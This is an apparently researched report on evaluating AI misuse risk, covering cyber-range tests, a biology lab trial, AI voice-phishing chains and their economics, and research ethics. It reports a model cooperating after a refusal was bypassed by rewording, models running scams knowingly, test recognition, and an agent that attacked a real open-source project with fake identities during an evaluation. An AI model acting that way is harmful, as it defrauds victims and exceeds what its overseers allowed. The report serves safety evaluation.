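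Its warning about computing has some support. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that performance was still improving at the largest budget tested, 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It also predicts that ranges without defences will soon fail to distinguish between the best models.

#### What the result supports about real attacks

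Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%. The bigger uncertainty is that all 12 runs attacked the same network, Zero Energy, so they show how reliably the model beats that network but not how many other hardened networks it could beat.

The result suggests that someone with an unrestricted version of either Astra model, and a foothold in a small, well-built network that nobody is watching, could probably take over the network for a few hundred dollars. That is well within the lowest budget tier in the attacker taxonomy, but it covers only the use of the model, not the cost of getting an unrestricted version. An attacker would have to steal one or obtain it by deceiving OpenAI's vetting programme for security professionals. An attacker using the public product instead would have to find a bypass that lasted through the whole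 attack.

AISI says its findings support OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both models. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Disabling the safeguards was right for testing this criterion because it concerns ability. The evidence is weaker for the start of the attack because the models began partly inside the target.

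Kimi K3's result is less dramatic but may be more relevant to a criminal without special access, because anyone can download this open-weight model. It averaged 17 steps in another simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed reports that the government agencies behind the test judged Kimi K3 able to attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directs it and gives it initial access.

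### Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial

The Zero Energy test had no human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helped 153 beginners do work in a real laboratory.

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless. Participants had to work out the methods and choose supplies themselves, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

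The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

#### The safeguards participants faced

The trial used the companies' released models with only the safety classifiers removed, so the models' trained refusals were presumably still in place. It was therefore closer to a test of the trained model without outside filters than to an as-shipped or helpful-only test.

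The trial tested whether beginners could turn a model's help into successful laboratory work. Refusals probably mattered little, because the participants asked about routine laboratory work with harmless materials. For the same reason, the trial provides almost no evidence about how well safeguards would stop someone who asked about a dangerous virus.

#### What the null result leaves open

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for AI users' success rate runs from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

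Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the data in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis because of the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

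The March 2026 trial, which found a fourfold gain on written tasks, used models of the same generation. The two findings are compatible because knowing the answer is only part of laboratory work. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource, possibly because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does.

Later models could do better where these failed. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. A model that made fewer such mistakes might remove that obstacle, as Hong and colleagues say newer specialised biology software does. Better written explanations might help much less with manual skills. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, so the results are mostly evidence about models that are now well over a year old.

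The trial excluded more skilled users, so it can't show whether they would gain more or less than beginners from the same model. They could recognise a wrong sequence and ask a better follow-up, which would let them get more from the model, but they might also gain less because they already know much of what it could tell them. Among the beginners, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more practice with a chatbot may not be enough.

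Other conditions made the work easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and didn't require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. But they banned homework and outside help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk. The trial is better evidence of what an unskilled person with a laboratory but no teacher could do in mid-2025.

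### Attackers' tools after the test

A test uses the tools available at the time, while attackers can keep improving theirs. Adding tools can greatly improve the same model's performance, as attack software did for Sonnet 5 in Booz Allen's tests and a web browser did for gpt-oss in biology. Similarly, AISI says its tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up for them.

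Events in late 2026 suggest that criminals are making such improvements. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, with software that security professionals had built to test their own defences.

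The NCSC also said that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The gains were in speed, scale, persistence and cost. A test that measures only whether a model can do something new would miss these gains, so evaluators should also record how long each success took and what it cost. Evaluators can't tell from the reported rise how much came from the software and how much from better models, but they could separate the two by running an old model on an old range with the new software.

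### Models that recognise a test

An evaluator usually assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would for a real user. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. If shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. This doesn't prove that a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, and the evidence that models do so in misuse tests is still limited.

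In the clearest case from 2026, a model misjudged what was part of the test. During an AISI cyber evaluation with internet access, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI says the agent created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who caught the code and rejected it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent concluded in its written reasoning that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real". The agent still appears to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

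If a model helps with an attack because it treats the victims as fictional, the test overstates how likely it is to help a real criminal. But a model that recognises a safety test may also refuse requests it would grant to an ordinary customer, which makes the product look safer than it is. Recognition matters less when testers are only measuring what a helpful-only model can do, provided it still performs as well as it can.

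Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by giving it the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with realistic details. They can also read its reasoning for remarks about being tested, though a model may recognise a test without writing that down. More realistic targets should also help, because a copy of a working system has fewer of the oddities that give a simulation away. Its defences are also the ones an attacker would meet. In one exercise, AISI staff spent two weeks using models to search a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, and found several real faults, including one that let an intruder impersonate other users.

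## Voice models and telephone fraud

Voice phishing, or "vishing", means calling someone under a false identity, such as that of a bank, an employer or a relative, to get money or private information. The fraudster may need little more than accounts with ordinary commercial services. Human callers traditionally held one conversation at a time, but AI systems that speak and listen can remove that limit. They also make it harder to choose what to test, because a single scam call may combine products from several companies, each with its own safeguards.

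### How a voice scam is assembled

A scam call needs a script, a voice, someone or something to hold the conversation, and a telephone line. A different company may supply each of these, and each company then sees only part of the scam.

| Stage | What the fraudster needs | Who can intervene, and what they see |
|---|---|---|
| Script | A story, a role for the caller, answers to likely objections | The language model's provider sees the request for the script |
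| Voice | A stock voice, or a copy of a particular person's | The voice service sees the text to be spoken and, for a copy, the sample recording |
| Live conversation | Quick, sensible replies to whatever the victim says | The provider of the conversational model sees the victim's words and the replies |
| Telephone line | A plausible number and a way to place calls | The calling service or phone company sees numbers, call lengths and volume |

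In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) describe ViKing, an automated voice phishing system they built for research. Twilio's service placed the call, Google's transcribed what the person said, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote a reply, and ElevenLabs turned the reply into speech. About 1,000 lines of code connected the parts. In the first pilot, the language model refused when the researchers told it outright to deceive people into giving up sensitive information, but it cooperated after they reworded the instructions.

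Some scams need AI for only one stage. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) describes a California woman who got a call from a man claiming that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He played a short recording of the daughter's panicked voice, and the mother wired him $5,400, although her daughter was actually at work. The man did the talking himself, so there was no conversational model that could have refused to help. If he made the clip with a commercial cloning service, its provider was the only AI company that could have stopped him.

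Other products combine the stages. In the Financial Times' *Voice phishing is AI fraud in real time*, an AI researcher says that joining separate speech tools through fragile telephone software used to be laborious but no longer is. A few lines of instruction were enough to make one such system act as a fraud officer warning of suspicious activity. A company that supplies the script, voice and conversation has the best chance of recognising a fraud because it sees the whole exchange, but a fraudster who bypasses its safeguards gets all three stages at once.

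### Why testing one model can miss the fraud

Fraudsters can choose which model to use, and models differ greatly in what they will do. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested whether ten current models would run a marketplace scam by text, in which the seller takes payment in advance for goods that will never arrive. Each model had 120 conversations. Grok refused every time. Muse took part in 65 and warned the buyer in most of the others. The remaining eight took part in almost all of theirs, and 73% of the conversations that went ahead ended in payment. In at least 133 of those, the model playing the seller had identified the scam and carried on.

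An evaluator who tested only Grok would correctly report that it had excellent safeguards, but would learn very little about how hard it is to find a model that will run a scam. The test was in text, but ViKing's language model also worked in text, with software converting the other person's speech to text and the model's replies to speech, so a model that will run a written scam would probably also run one by phone in a system built that way.

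A fraudster who splits the work between companies also hides its purpose from each of them. A voice service might receive a sentence asking a customer to confirm a recent purchase. Banks make the same request every day, so the words alone don't reveal that the caller isn't a bank. The phone company may notice thousands of short calls, but these could equally come from a pharmacy's reminder service. A test that gives each service an openly fraudulent request therefore includes a clue that a real fraudster would leave out.

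The obvious remedy is to test the whole chain of services a fraudster would use. Testers would get a goal, such as making a working call to a colleague who has agreed to receive it, and permission to replace any supplier that refuses. They would record each refusal, any account closures, and the time and money each replacement took. If testers can find another service that accepts the same job in ten minutes, the refusal would delay a fraudster by only ten minutes. Tests of single products remain useful to the companies that make them, which want to know whether their product is easier to misuse than others.

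### OpenAI's tests of GPT-Live

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers two voice models that can listen and speak at the same time and pass harder work to other OpenAI models. OpenAI tested them in several ways, and the results apply to different versions of the system.

OpenAI scored the models' answers for safety in two sets of tests, with the models able to delegate work as they do in the released product. The first set used recordings that real users had agreed to share. OpenAI picked difficult cases in which the older voice models had not given ideal responses. For the second set, OpenAI wrote prompts based on its safety policies, focusing on rare cases and the boundaries between allowed and forbidden, and converted them to speech. The new models did about as well as the old ones or better in both sets. The largest drop that OpenAI mentions, from 0.88 to 0.82 for GPT-Live-1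 on users' emotional reliance, was not statistically significant.

The red-teaming was closer to a worst case. Internal and external testers attacked the models with no system-level safeguards, once before any safety training and in two more rounds as the training improved. Their attacks covered scams, manipulation and impersonation, among other subjects. OpenAI says that the models complied with its policies on voice cloning and impersonation by default, and that follow-up rounds confirmed its fixes for other problems. It gives no success rates for the attacks. The released product adds live checks on what the user and the model say that can interrupt a response, play a spoken warning or end the conversation.

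None of the scores measures how often people abuse the product. OpenAI says the tests with real recordings are "not prevalence weighted", meaning that difficult cases appear far more often than in ordinary use. If a model fails on 18% of such cases, and we assume for illustration that they make up one in 1,000 conversations, it fails in about one in 5,600 conversations. The same calculation for fraud requires knowing how common fraudulent requests are. The recordings can't show this, because people planning a fraud are unlikely to volunteer their conversations for research.

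The choice of cases also favors the new models. OpenAI selected prompts that the older models had handled badly, so a new model that was no better overall but made different mistakes would probably score higher on them. The comparison is still a reasonable way to check whether known weaknesses have improved.

Telephone fraud poses a further problem for tests like these, which mostly treat the person speaking to the model as the one who may misuse it. In an automated scam call, that person is the victim, and the fraudster, who gave the model its instructions beforehand, may say nothing. A filter that examines only the speaker's words will pick up only the words of a worried customer. Checking what the model says is more promising, because the request for a password or a payment comes from the model, and ending the call at that point would protect the victim.

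### Heiding and colleagues' survey of 4,100 adults

The GPT-Live tests concern what a model will say, while Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, studied how people respond to what a voice model says. They recruited 4,100 people to represent American adults who use the internet and randomly assigned each to one of 37 conditions. Each person heard one recording or read one transcript, rated the caller on five-point scales, and said whether they would comply with the request.

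The six voice models were Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. The five scams were a MasterCard call, a Gmail account call, a request for a donation, a story about the police and a grandmother, and a call from a sister in distress, which used a voice cloned with ElevenLabs. For comparison, some participants heard human callers instead.

Across the AI scams, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure. The rate was highest, at 36.1%, for the scam that used a cloned voice of a sister. Counting "unsure" as compliance is defensible, since a hesitant person may give in when a caller keeps pressing, but it makes the figure an upper estimate of how many people intended to comply. The combined figure does not show how many had decided to comply and how many were unsure.

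The overall rate also depends on the mix of scams in the study. The odds of compliance with the call in the sister's cloned voice were 5.33 times those for the MasterCard call, which implies a compliance rate of roughly 10% for MasterCard if the researchers made no other adjustments. The rate for the Gmail call was about as low. A study with more calls from banks and fewer from relatives would have reported a lower average with the same voice models.

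#### How much the voice mattered

The sister call's 36.1% may not be an effect of voice cloning, because that call also had the most alarming story. A human voice asking for a donation reached 32.6%. If the 37 groups were about equal in size, each had around 110 people, and a gap of 3.5 percentage points between two such groups could easily be chance. To isolate the effect of cloning, researchers would have to compare the same distress call in a cloned voice and in a stranger's.

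This format also couldn't test how people respond to a voice they know. Participants heard a recording made in advance, so the voice can't have been that of each listener's own sister. A good copy of a familiar voice might be far more persuasive than the one in the study, or the listener might notice something wrong with it. *It Really Worked!* came closer to the real situation by staging scam calls with cloned familiar voices and trusted caller IDs. It had only 14 participants, in seven pairs of relatives or friends, so its results can show how those people reacted but not how often such calls succeed.

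In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people sorted 16 scam-style recordings, half of them AI-generated, and scored 37.5% on average, which is worse than guessing. They identified the AI voices as AI about 70% of the time, but identified the human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time. People had become suspicious of every voice, so the 70% detection rate is a less useful defence than it sounds.

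Recognizing that a caller is an AI may not protect people much. Heiding and colleagues found that the best predictor of compliance was how persuasive people considered the caller, whether or not they believed the caller was human. The same people reported both persuasiveness and compliance, so part of the link may run the other way, because people already inclined to comply will tend to rate the caller as persuasive. Several interviewees said the AI voices made them warier than a transcript with the same words, so a better voice may not make a scam more effective.

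#### What the recordings leave out

The compliance rates measure only what happened after a product had made a recording. They do not show how often any of the six models refused, so two products with the same rate could differ completely in how hard it was to get the recording. If one accepted the first script and another refused twenty versions before a tester found wording that worked, listeners would still hear a finished call from each. To interpret the results as evidence about safeguards, a reader needs to know for each product whether the testers used the app or the developer interface, who wrote the script, how many attempts failed and why.

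The rates are better evidence of how persuasive a voice model's output is if someone can get it. They could be too low because a recording can't answer questions or adapt when the listener hesitates, or too high because it can't stumble over an unexpected reply.

Heiding and colleagues disclose that four of the eight authors work at Meta, which makes Llama Full Duplex. Listeners rated that model less humanlike than Sesame, and the researchers estimated that fraudsters would lose money using it. Both findings are plausible, and OpenAI's voice mode also did poorly on both measures. But a comparison of rival products is more convincing when no competitor takes part, so an independent team should repeat this one.

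### Stated intentions, role play and live calls

People may not accurately predict whether they would send money to a caller, and even those who are sure they wouldn't may panic during a real call. Researchers have tried several ways to measure behaviour more directly.

In 2024, Figueiredo and colleagues tested ViKing, an AI voice system, through real telephone calls to 240 participants playing the secretary of an invented company. The participants had the company's public and confidential details in front of them. Each took three calls in random order without knowing that the callers were AI. Two calls were harmless. In the other, the caller tried to get the chief executive's private number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number, all fictitious.

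Of the 240 participants, 124 (52%) gave up the information. The researchers ran the study in four waves of 60 people, with stronger warnings each time.

| What participants knew | Gave up the information |
|---|---|
| To act professionally | 77% |
| Not to disclose sensitive information to unknown callers | 58% |
| Examples of what counts as sensitive | 38% |
| That callers had already attacked the company | 33% |

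The large decline shows how much the result depends on the instructions. Someone playing a secretary has no savings to lose and a strong reason to be helpful, since the researchers are paying for cooperation. However, a third of the last group disclosed the information right after being warned about this kind of call. Of those who didn't disclose it, about four in ten put the caller off, for example by offering to pass the request to a colleague, and the bot then hung up.

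ViKing was also clumsy by present standards. In a quarter of the calls, its replies took more than 2.1 seconds on average. It interrupted people who were spelling out a password, and 82% of participants said they had realised it was AI immediately or after a few exchanges. Models that listen while they speak, such as GPT-Live, address the first two faults. The published version, *Sounds Vishy* (2025), showed that an automated call could work, but its 52% figure does not describe today's models or real victims.

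Another 2024 paper, *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested what happens after the victim believes the caller. Its agents could carry out the actions that common phone scams require, but the paper did not measure whether they could persuade anyone. Neither experiment covers a scam from start to finish.

In 2019 *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* measured behaviour directly through covert calls, reporting ten experiments in one working week on 3,000 university participants who had no warning. A falsified caller ID made them significantly more likely to reveal their social security numbers. The study is useful here partly because it did not involve AI. The telephone line, which is the stage AI evaluators are least likely to test, affected how many people fell for the call.

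Researchers can count how many people click on a phishing email. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, sent personalised messages to 101 people. The click rate was 54% for fully automated messages, the same as for messages by human experts, and 12% for a control message. Clicking is real behaviour, but it is still several steps short of losing money, and an email doesn't require a live conversation as a phone call does.

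Large experiments with live AI calls are possible. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that 4,300 American adults discussed politics by telephone with an AI caller, and that whether the voice sounded male or female made no meaningful difference to persuasion. A study of the same size could compare how often people agree to a harmless request, such as to fill in a form, when the caller is an AI and when the caller is human. This would avoid most of the ethical problems of deceiving people with a simulated fraud.

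Evaluations should compare AI callers with human ones because fraudsters already have people who can make calls. KnowBe4's *Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing* describes a live calling contest between a human team and an AI caller built from products costing at most $20 a month each. The humans won, which KnowBe4 attributes to their cover story rather than to any distrust of the AI. KnowBe4 sells training against such attacks, and one contest is weak evidence, but the result fits the finding that the story matters more than the voice.

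### The economics of an automated caller

Most telephone fraudsters want money, so a useful threat model includes their costs. Heiding and colleagues estimated that an automated caller takes 260 hours to develop. At $62 an hour, the average wage of a machine-learning engineer, development would cost $16,120. A fraudster using ElevenLabs would have to call continuously for 226 days to recover this cost, compared with 282 days for Gemini and 655 for Sesame. The other three products would lose money on every hour of calling.

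Dividing the development cost by those periods gives the hourly profit on which they are based. The last two columns of the table are illustrations that use the same inputs.

| Product | Break-even, calling day and night | Implied profit per hour | Break-even with 30 lines, eight hours a day | Calling time needed to pay for a $62 account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 226 days | $2.97 | 23 days | 21 hours |
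| Gemini | 282 days | $2.38 | 28 days | 26 hours |
| Sesame | 655 days | $1.03 | 66 days | 60 hours |

The small profit of $1 to $3 an hour is for a single line, and software can run many lines at once. With 30 lines, each earning that much, the wait for a return would shrink to between three and ten weeks, even if the fraudster called only during working hours. He would need enough telephone numbers, and the profit per line might fall as he ran out of promising victims.

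Heiding and colleagues put the loss from human callers at $27 an hour, but that assumes American wages. In an online comment, Heiding said that a worker in the Philippines earning about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, though he expected this to change. The marginal risk of AI voices therefore lies more in how fast a gang can expand than in lower costs, since it can add lines without recruiting, training or trusting anyone.

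#### What refusals and account closures would change

Suppose the voice company closes fraudulent accounts, and replacing one takes an hour of the engineer's time, which costs $62. On a single line, an ElevenLabs account would then have to stay open for 21 hours of calling to recover that cost. If the company closed each account after 48 hours of calling, the break-even point would move from 226 days to about 400 for ElevenLabs, and from 282 days to about 616 for Gemini. Under the same condition, the fraudster using Sesame would lose about 27 cents an hour and never recover his costs.

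Account monitoring may work well against a small operator. But a fraudster running 30 lines on one ElevenLabs account would recover the cost of the account in 42 minutes. Accounts can also be had for much less than $62 if signing up takes only five minutes and a stolen card. To make the fraud unprofitable, ElevenLabs would have to detect it within the first hour or make new accounts expensive.

A model that refuses the first script, as ViKing's did, adds a one-time development cost, while one that keeps refusing in the middle of calls reduces the fraudster's profit every day. If getting round the first refusal took 40 more hours, at a cost of $2,480, a fraudster using ElevenLabs would break even 35 days later. For refusals during calls, suppose, with invented figures, that a line takes in $10.00 an hour and spends $7.03, leaving the $2.97 in the table. If one call in ten fails because the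 model refuses, and failed calls cost as much as the others, the hourly profit falls to $1.97 and the break-even point moves to about 341 days. If three in ten fail, the line no longer makes a profit.

The same calculation shows how sensitive the original estimate is to its assumptions. If real people paid 30% less than assumed, perhaps because some who say they would comply don't, the hypothetical business would make no profit even without safeguards. Development may also cost less than $16,120, since ViKing's code was only about 1,000 lines long. The estimates show that the business was close to break-even, where modest changes in price, success rate or safeguards determine whether it is profitable, but they can't be used to predict how much fraud to expect.

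### Tests of voice-cloning products

Voice-cloning companies can intervene when a user tries to copy a voice. Abuse is relatively easy to define at that point, because the company can check whether the speaker has agreed. It could, for instance, require the speaker to read out a sentence chosen on the spot, then compare that recording with the sample. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, examined six cloning products in 2025. With four of them, its testers could copy a voice from publicly available audio, and the companies had no technical means of checking that the speaker had consented.

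That is an as-shipped test with an ordinary user, which suits this threat well because the man who called the California mother needed a few seconds of speech and no skill in defeating safeguards. It is less clear whether the products have improved. The AI Downside's *AI Voice-Cloning Scams* (2026) says that most cloning tools still do little more than ask users to tick a box confirming they have permission, but this is the judgement of a campaigning website that names no author.

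A fuller test would continue past the consent check. Testers could clone a colleague's voice with the colleague's agreement but without the proof of consent the product requires, then use the clone to speak a plea for money and see whether the company blocks the text or closes the account. They should also report how good the clone sounds over a telephone line, which hides many faults. A test that only records whether cloning from a ten-second clip eventually succeeded would give the same score to a tick-box that stops nobody and a consent check that takes a determined person an hour to defeat, though the two are very different safeguards.

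### Criminal kits built on commercial services

Reports from 2026 show that criminals have built chains like ViKing's. The security company Group-IB investigated Balonx Sistema, a kit for defrauding customers of more than 20 Mexican financial institutions, after its developers accidentally exposed their code. One module, CallFlow, makes automated calls in the voice of a bank employee called Carolina. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes the victim's speech, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes the replies, and ElevenLabs supplies the voice. The operators run their own telephone server, which handles 30 calls at once by default.

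These criminals used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that has long been superseded, which suggests they wanted something cheap, quick and good enough. Testing how persuasive the newest voice model could be with its safeguards removed would not have measured the risk they posed. A more relevant test would have measured how long an account making hundreds of calls in the name of a Mexican bank stays open.

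Group-IB found campaigns prepared against several banks. It also found a control panel that displays success rates, but it doesn't report the rates. The more than 1,100 sets of stolen credentials and financial details are a total for the whole kit, which includes fake banking pages and malicious phone software, so they don't measure how well the AI calls work. Group-IB says most victims couldn't distinguish the calls from human ones, but it cites no test of this. Most participants in the ViKing study noticed the difference, although that study used an earlier system.

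Kits also spread the cost of development across many fraudsters. SecureLogix describes ATHR, which combines fake emails with AI phone calls and sells for $4,000 plus 10% of the profits. If ATHR's calls earned what Heiding and colleagues estimated, a buyer running one continuous line would recover the $4,000 after about 62 days at the ElevenLabs rate, or 181 days at Sesame's, instead of 226 or 655. The buyer would also need no programming skill, so an attacker profile that requires the ability to build the system is already out of date.

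An earlier kit from a group called GXC Team let customers order an AI-generated call that told victims to hand over their security codes. Group-IB says Spanish authorities attribute millions of euros in losses to GXC Team, again without separating out the losses from the calls.

Not all recent voice scams involve AI. Okta's *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* describes a web console that human callers use to manage targets, fake pages and stolen passwords. Rowe (2026), in *Voice-Based Phishing Sees a "Significant Surge"*, reports that the security firm Mandiant traced 11% of the intrusions it saw in 2025 to interactive voice phishing and 6% to email. The 11% figure covers voice phishing in general, so the rise does not measure how much voice models have added.

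### Which threat model fits which voice risk

The evidence supports testing different systems against different attackers, depending on the fraud.

| Risk | Attacker to assume | What to test | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single call using a relative's voice | One person with a short recording and no technical skill | The cloning product as shipped | Time and cost to get a usable copy without consent |
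| Mass calls through commercial services | A small gang with a kit, spare accounts and a choice of suppliers | The whole chain as shipped, with account monitoring on | Calls completed, and profit, before each account closes |
| Mass calls from the gang's own machines | The same gang, plus someone who can run downloaded models | Open-weight speech and language models with their refusals removed | Success and cost per call, compared with commercial services |
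| A new model that persuades better than people | A well-funded group that has got past the safeguards | The voice model with its safeguards removed, in live calls with a harmless request | Persuasion compared with skilled human callers |

The second row is the realistic case for most of today's telephone fraud. These fraudsters work for profit and will abandon a supplier that becomes expensive, so an evaluator learns more from the price of the cheapest chain that works than from the strength of the best-defended model. Testing one leading model with its safeguards removed measures something these fraudsters have little reason to care about.

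Phone scammers could switch from commercial voice services to models they run themselves. In 2024, a ViKing scam call cost 39 cents, of which 28 went to the voice service, ElevenLabs. Speech software that runs on a user's own computer already existed, but the researchers preferred ElevenLabs for its mix of quality and speed. A gang that used a free voice model of similar quality would pay about 11 cents a call plus the cost of computing, and no voice company could close its account. If it also ran the language model itself, only the telephone companies could still cut it off.

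## Ethical limits on misuse testing

The most realistic test of an AI phone scam would involve calling people without warning and trying to take their savings. Nobody should run that test, so evaluators have to run a less realistic one, and what they leave out affects what the result can show. Before testing begins, they should decide whether to make a dangerous model, deceive people, or break a product's terms of use, and how much to publish.

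### Making a dangerous model

Someone could steal or leak a model without safeguards. A company that makes a helpful-only model just to report test results therefore takes on a security risk it would otherwise avoid. Bowen and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal and answer that the company can guard the model well and restrict access to it.

How much security is enough depends on what a thief would gain. Someone who could steal a helpful-only model could probably steal the ordinary weights too, and training away refusals takes little compute. The helpful-only copy therefore adds little risk if the company guards it as closely as the original. The risk grows if researchers keep spare copies after the tests or send them to outsiders. Losing a maliciously fine-tuned model is more dangerous, because the thief also gets the skills that the testers added. This is true even when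 the original weights are public, so OpenAI had good reason to withhold its altered versions of gpt-oss.

Companies can reduce the risk by letting outside testers use the model remotely and by deleting it on a fixed date. Bowen and colleagues also want government agencies to have access to versions without safeguards, under strict security rules. Remote access would suit these agencies too, because every extra copy is another target for theft. But guarding the files doesn't protect bystanders during a test. In the AISI evaluation where an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project, the danger came from the agent's internet access.

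Evaluators can sometimes use a harmless task instead of a dangerous model, as Bowen and colleagues did with mild chemistry questions. They treat the scores as a lower bound, though, and say that an ideal test would use a version of the model without safeguards.

Harmless substitute tests are most useful when their results are clear. If a model fails at basic laboratory reasoning that any weapon would require, the company will probably learn little from making a more dangerous version of it. If the model beats experts on a harmless version of every difficult step, the company can adopt strict protections without further proof. Results in between may justify making the more dangerous version. A company that relies on substitutes alone can overestimate or underestimate the risk, because a model may know the harmless chemistry but not the dangerous kind, or have dangerous knowledge that the harmless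 questions don't test. Substitutes work better for fraud, since persuading someone to fill in a harmless form takes much the same skill as persuading them to reveal a password.

### The study of older volunteers

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older people. They recruited unpaid volunteers through a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. The volunteers agreed to join "a behavioral study on emails", which was true but didn't mention phishing. Harvard's ethics committee approved the study, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication that reprinted Reuters' account of the work.

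Reuters journalists collaborated with the researchers. They got several dozen emails from ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI, and picked the nine that seemed most persuasive. Each volunteer received between one and three. Anyone who clicked a link immediately saw a page that explained the email was part of a study and asked some follow-up questions. The researchers took no money or bank details.

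Twelve people (11%) clicked. Heiding and Lermen call them "compromised", although a victim of a real scam would still have to enter information or send money. The sample is small, so the true rate for similar people could be from about 6% to 18%. The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails and got several within a few days, which may have made them more careful. Picking the most persuasive emails probably raised the rate, though a criminal gang would do the same.

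Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* compares the 11% with the 5.8% success rate of simulated phishing emails that clients of the security firm Proofpoint send to their own employees. But the 11% is a share of people, not of emails. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 emails, of which 12 (4.5%) succeeded, slightly lower than the rate in Proofpoint's data. The study shows that chatbots can write emails that fool some older people, but it doesn't show that these emails work better than ordinary phishing emails.

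The risk to the volunteers was low, and several said they appreciated what they had learned. One man who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, had nearly lost money in a real scam some months earlier. A simulated scam might upset someone with that experience, but a study that excluded such people would miss some of those most likely to be victims. The explanatory page reaches only people who click, so researchers need another way to tell the rest what the study was about.

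The earlier experiment in which 54% of people clicked on fully automated emails involved more deception. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, without mentioning phishing or click tracking. They considered the deception necessary because a warning would have made people suspicious.

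A university review board checked that the study was ethical and used no more personal information than it needed. That mattered because its software searched the web for details about each participant and used them to write the phishing emails. Afterwards, participants got a full explanation and advice on avoiding phishing and removing personal information from the web.

The difference between 54% and 11% doesn't measure the effect of the deception, because the participants and the emails also differed. To measure it, researchers could run a single study and randomly assign half the volunteers to get a vague description and half to get a specific one.

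### Surveys, consented calls and unannounced calls

Live calls raise harder ethical questions than emails. Researchers can read an email before they send it, but they can't check in advance everything an AI caller will say, and a caller can keep pressing someone who is becoming distressed.

| Design | What it can show | What it misses | Main risk to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey with a recorded call | How convincing people find the voice and story, and what they think they would do | Behaviour under pressure | An upsetting story |
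| Live call to someone who has agreed | Whether the AI can hold a conversation and get someone to comply | The reaction of someone with no warning and their own money at stake | Stress, or revealing real information by accident |
| Unannounced live call | What people do when they believe the call is real | Whether they would have gone on to lose money | Fear and loss of privacy, with no chance to refuse |

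Heiding and colleagues' survey of 4,100 adults used the first design, and the ViKing experiment, in which people played a company secretary, used the second. The 2019 study of university telephone scams used the third, but with recordings rather than AI.

An unannounced call can reach someone who is recently bereaved, has dementia or is driving. Afterwards, the person may cancel their bank cards or ignore a real warning from their bank without the researchers ever knowing. These risks are hard to justify when a less harmful design can answer most of the question.

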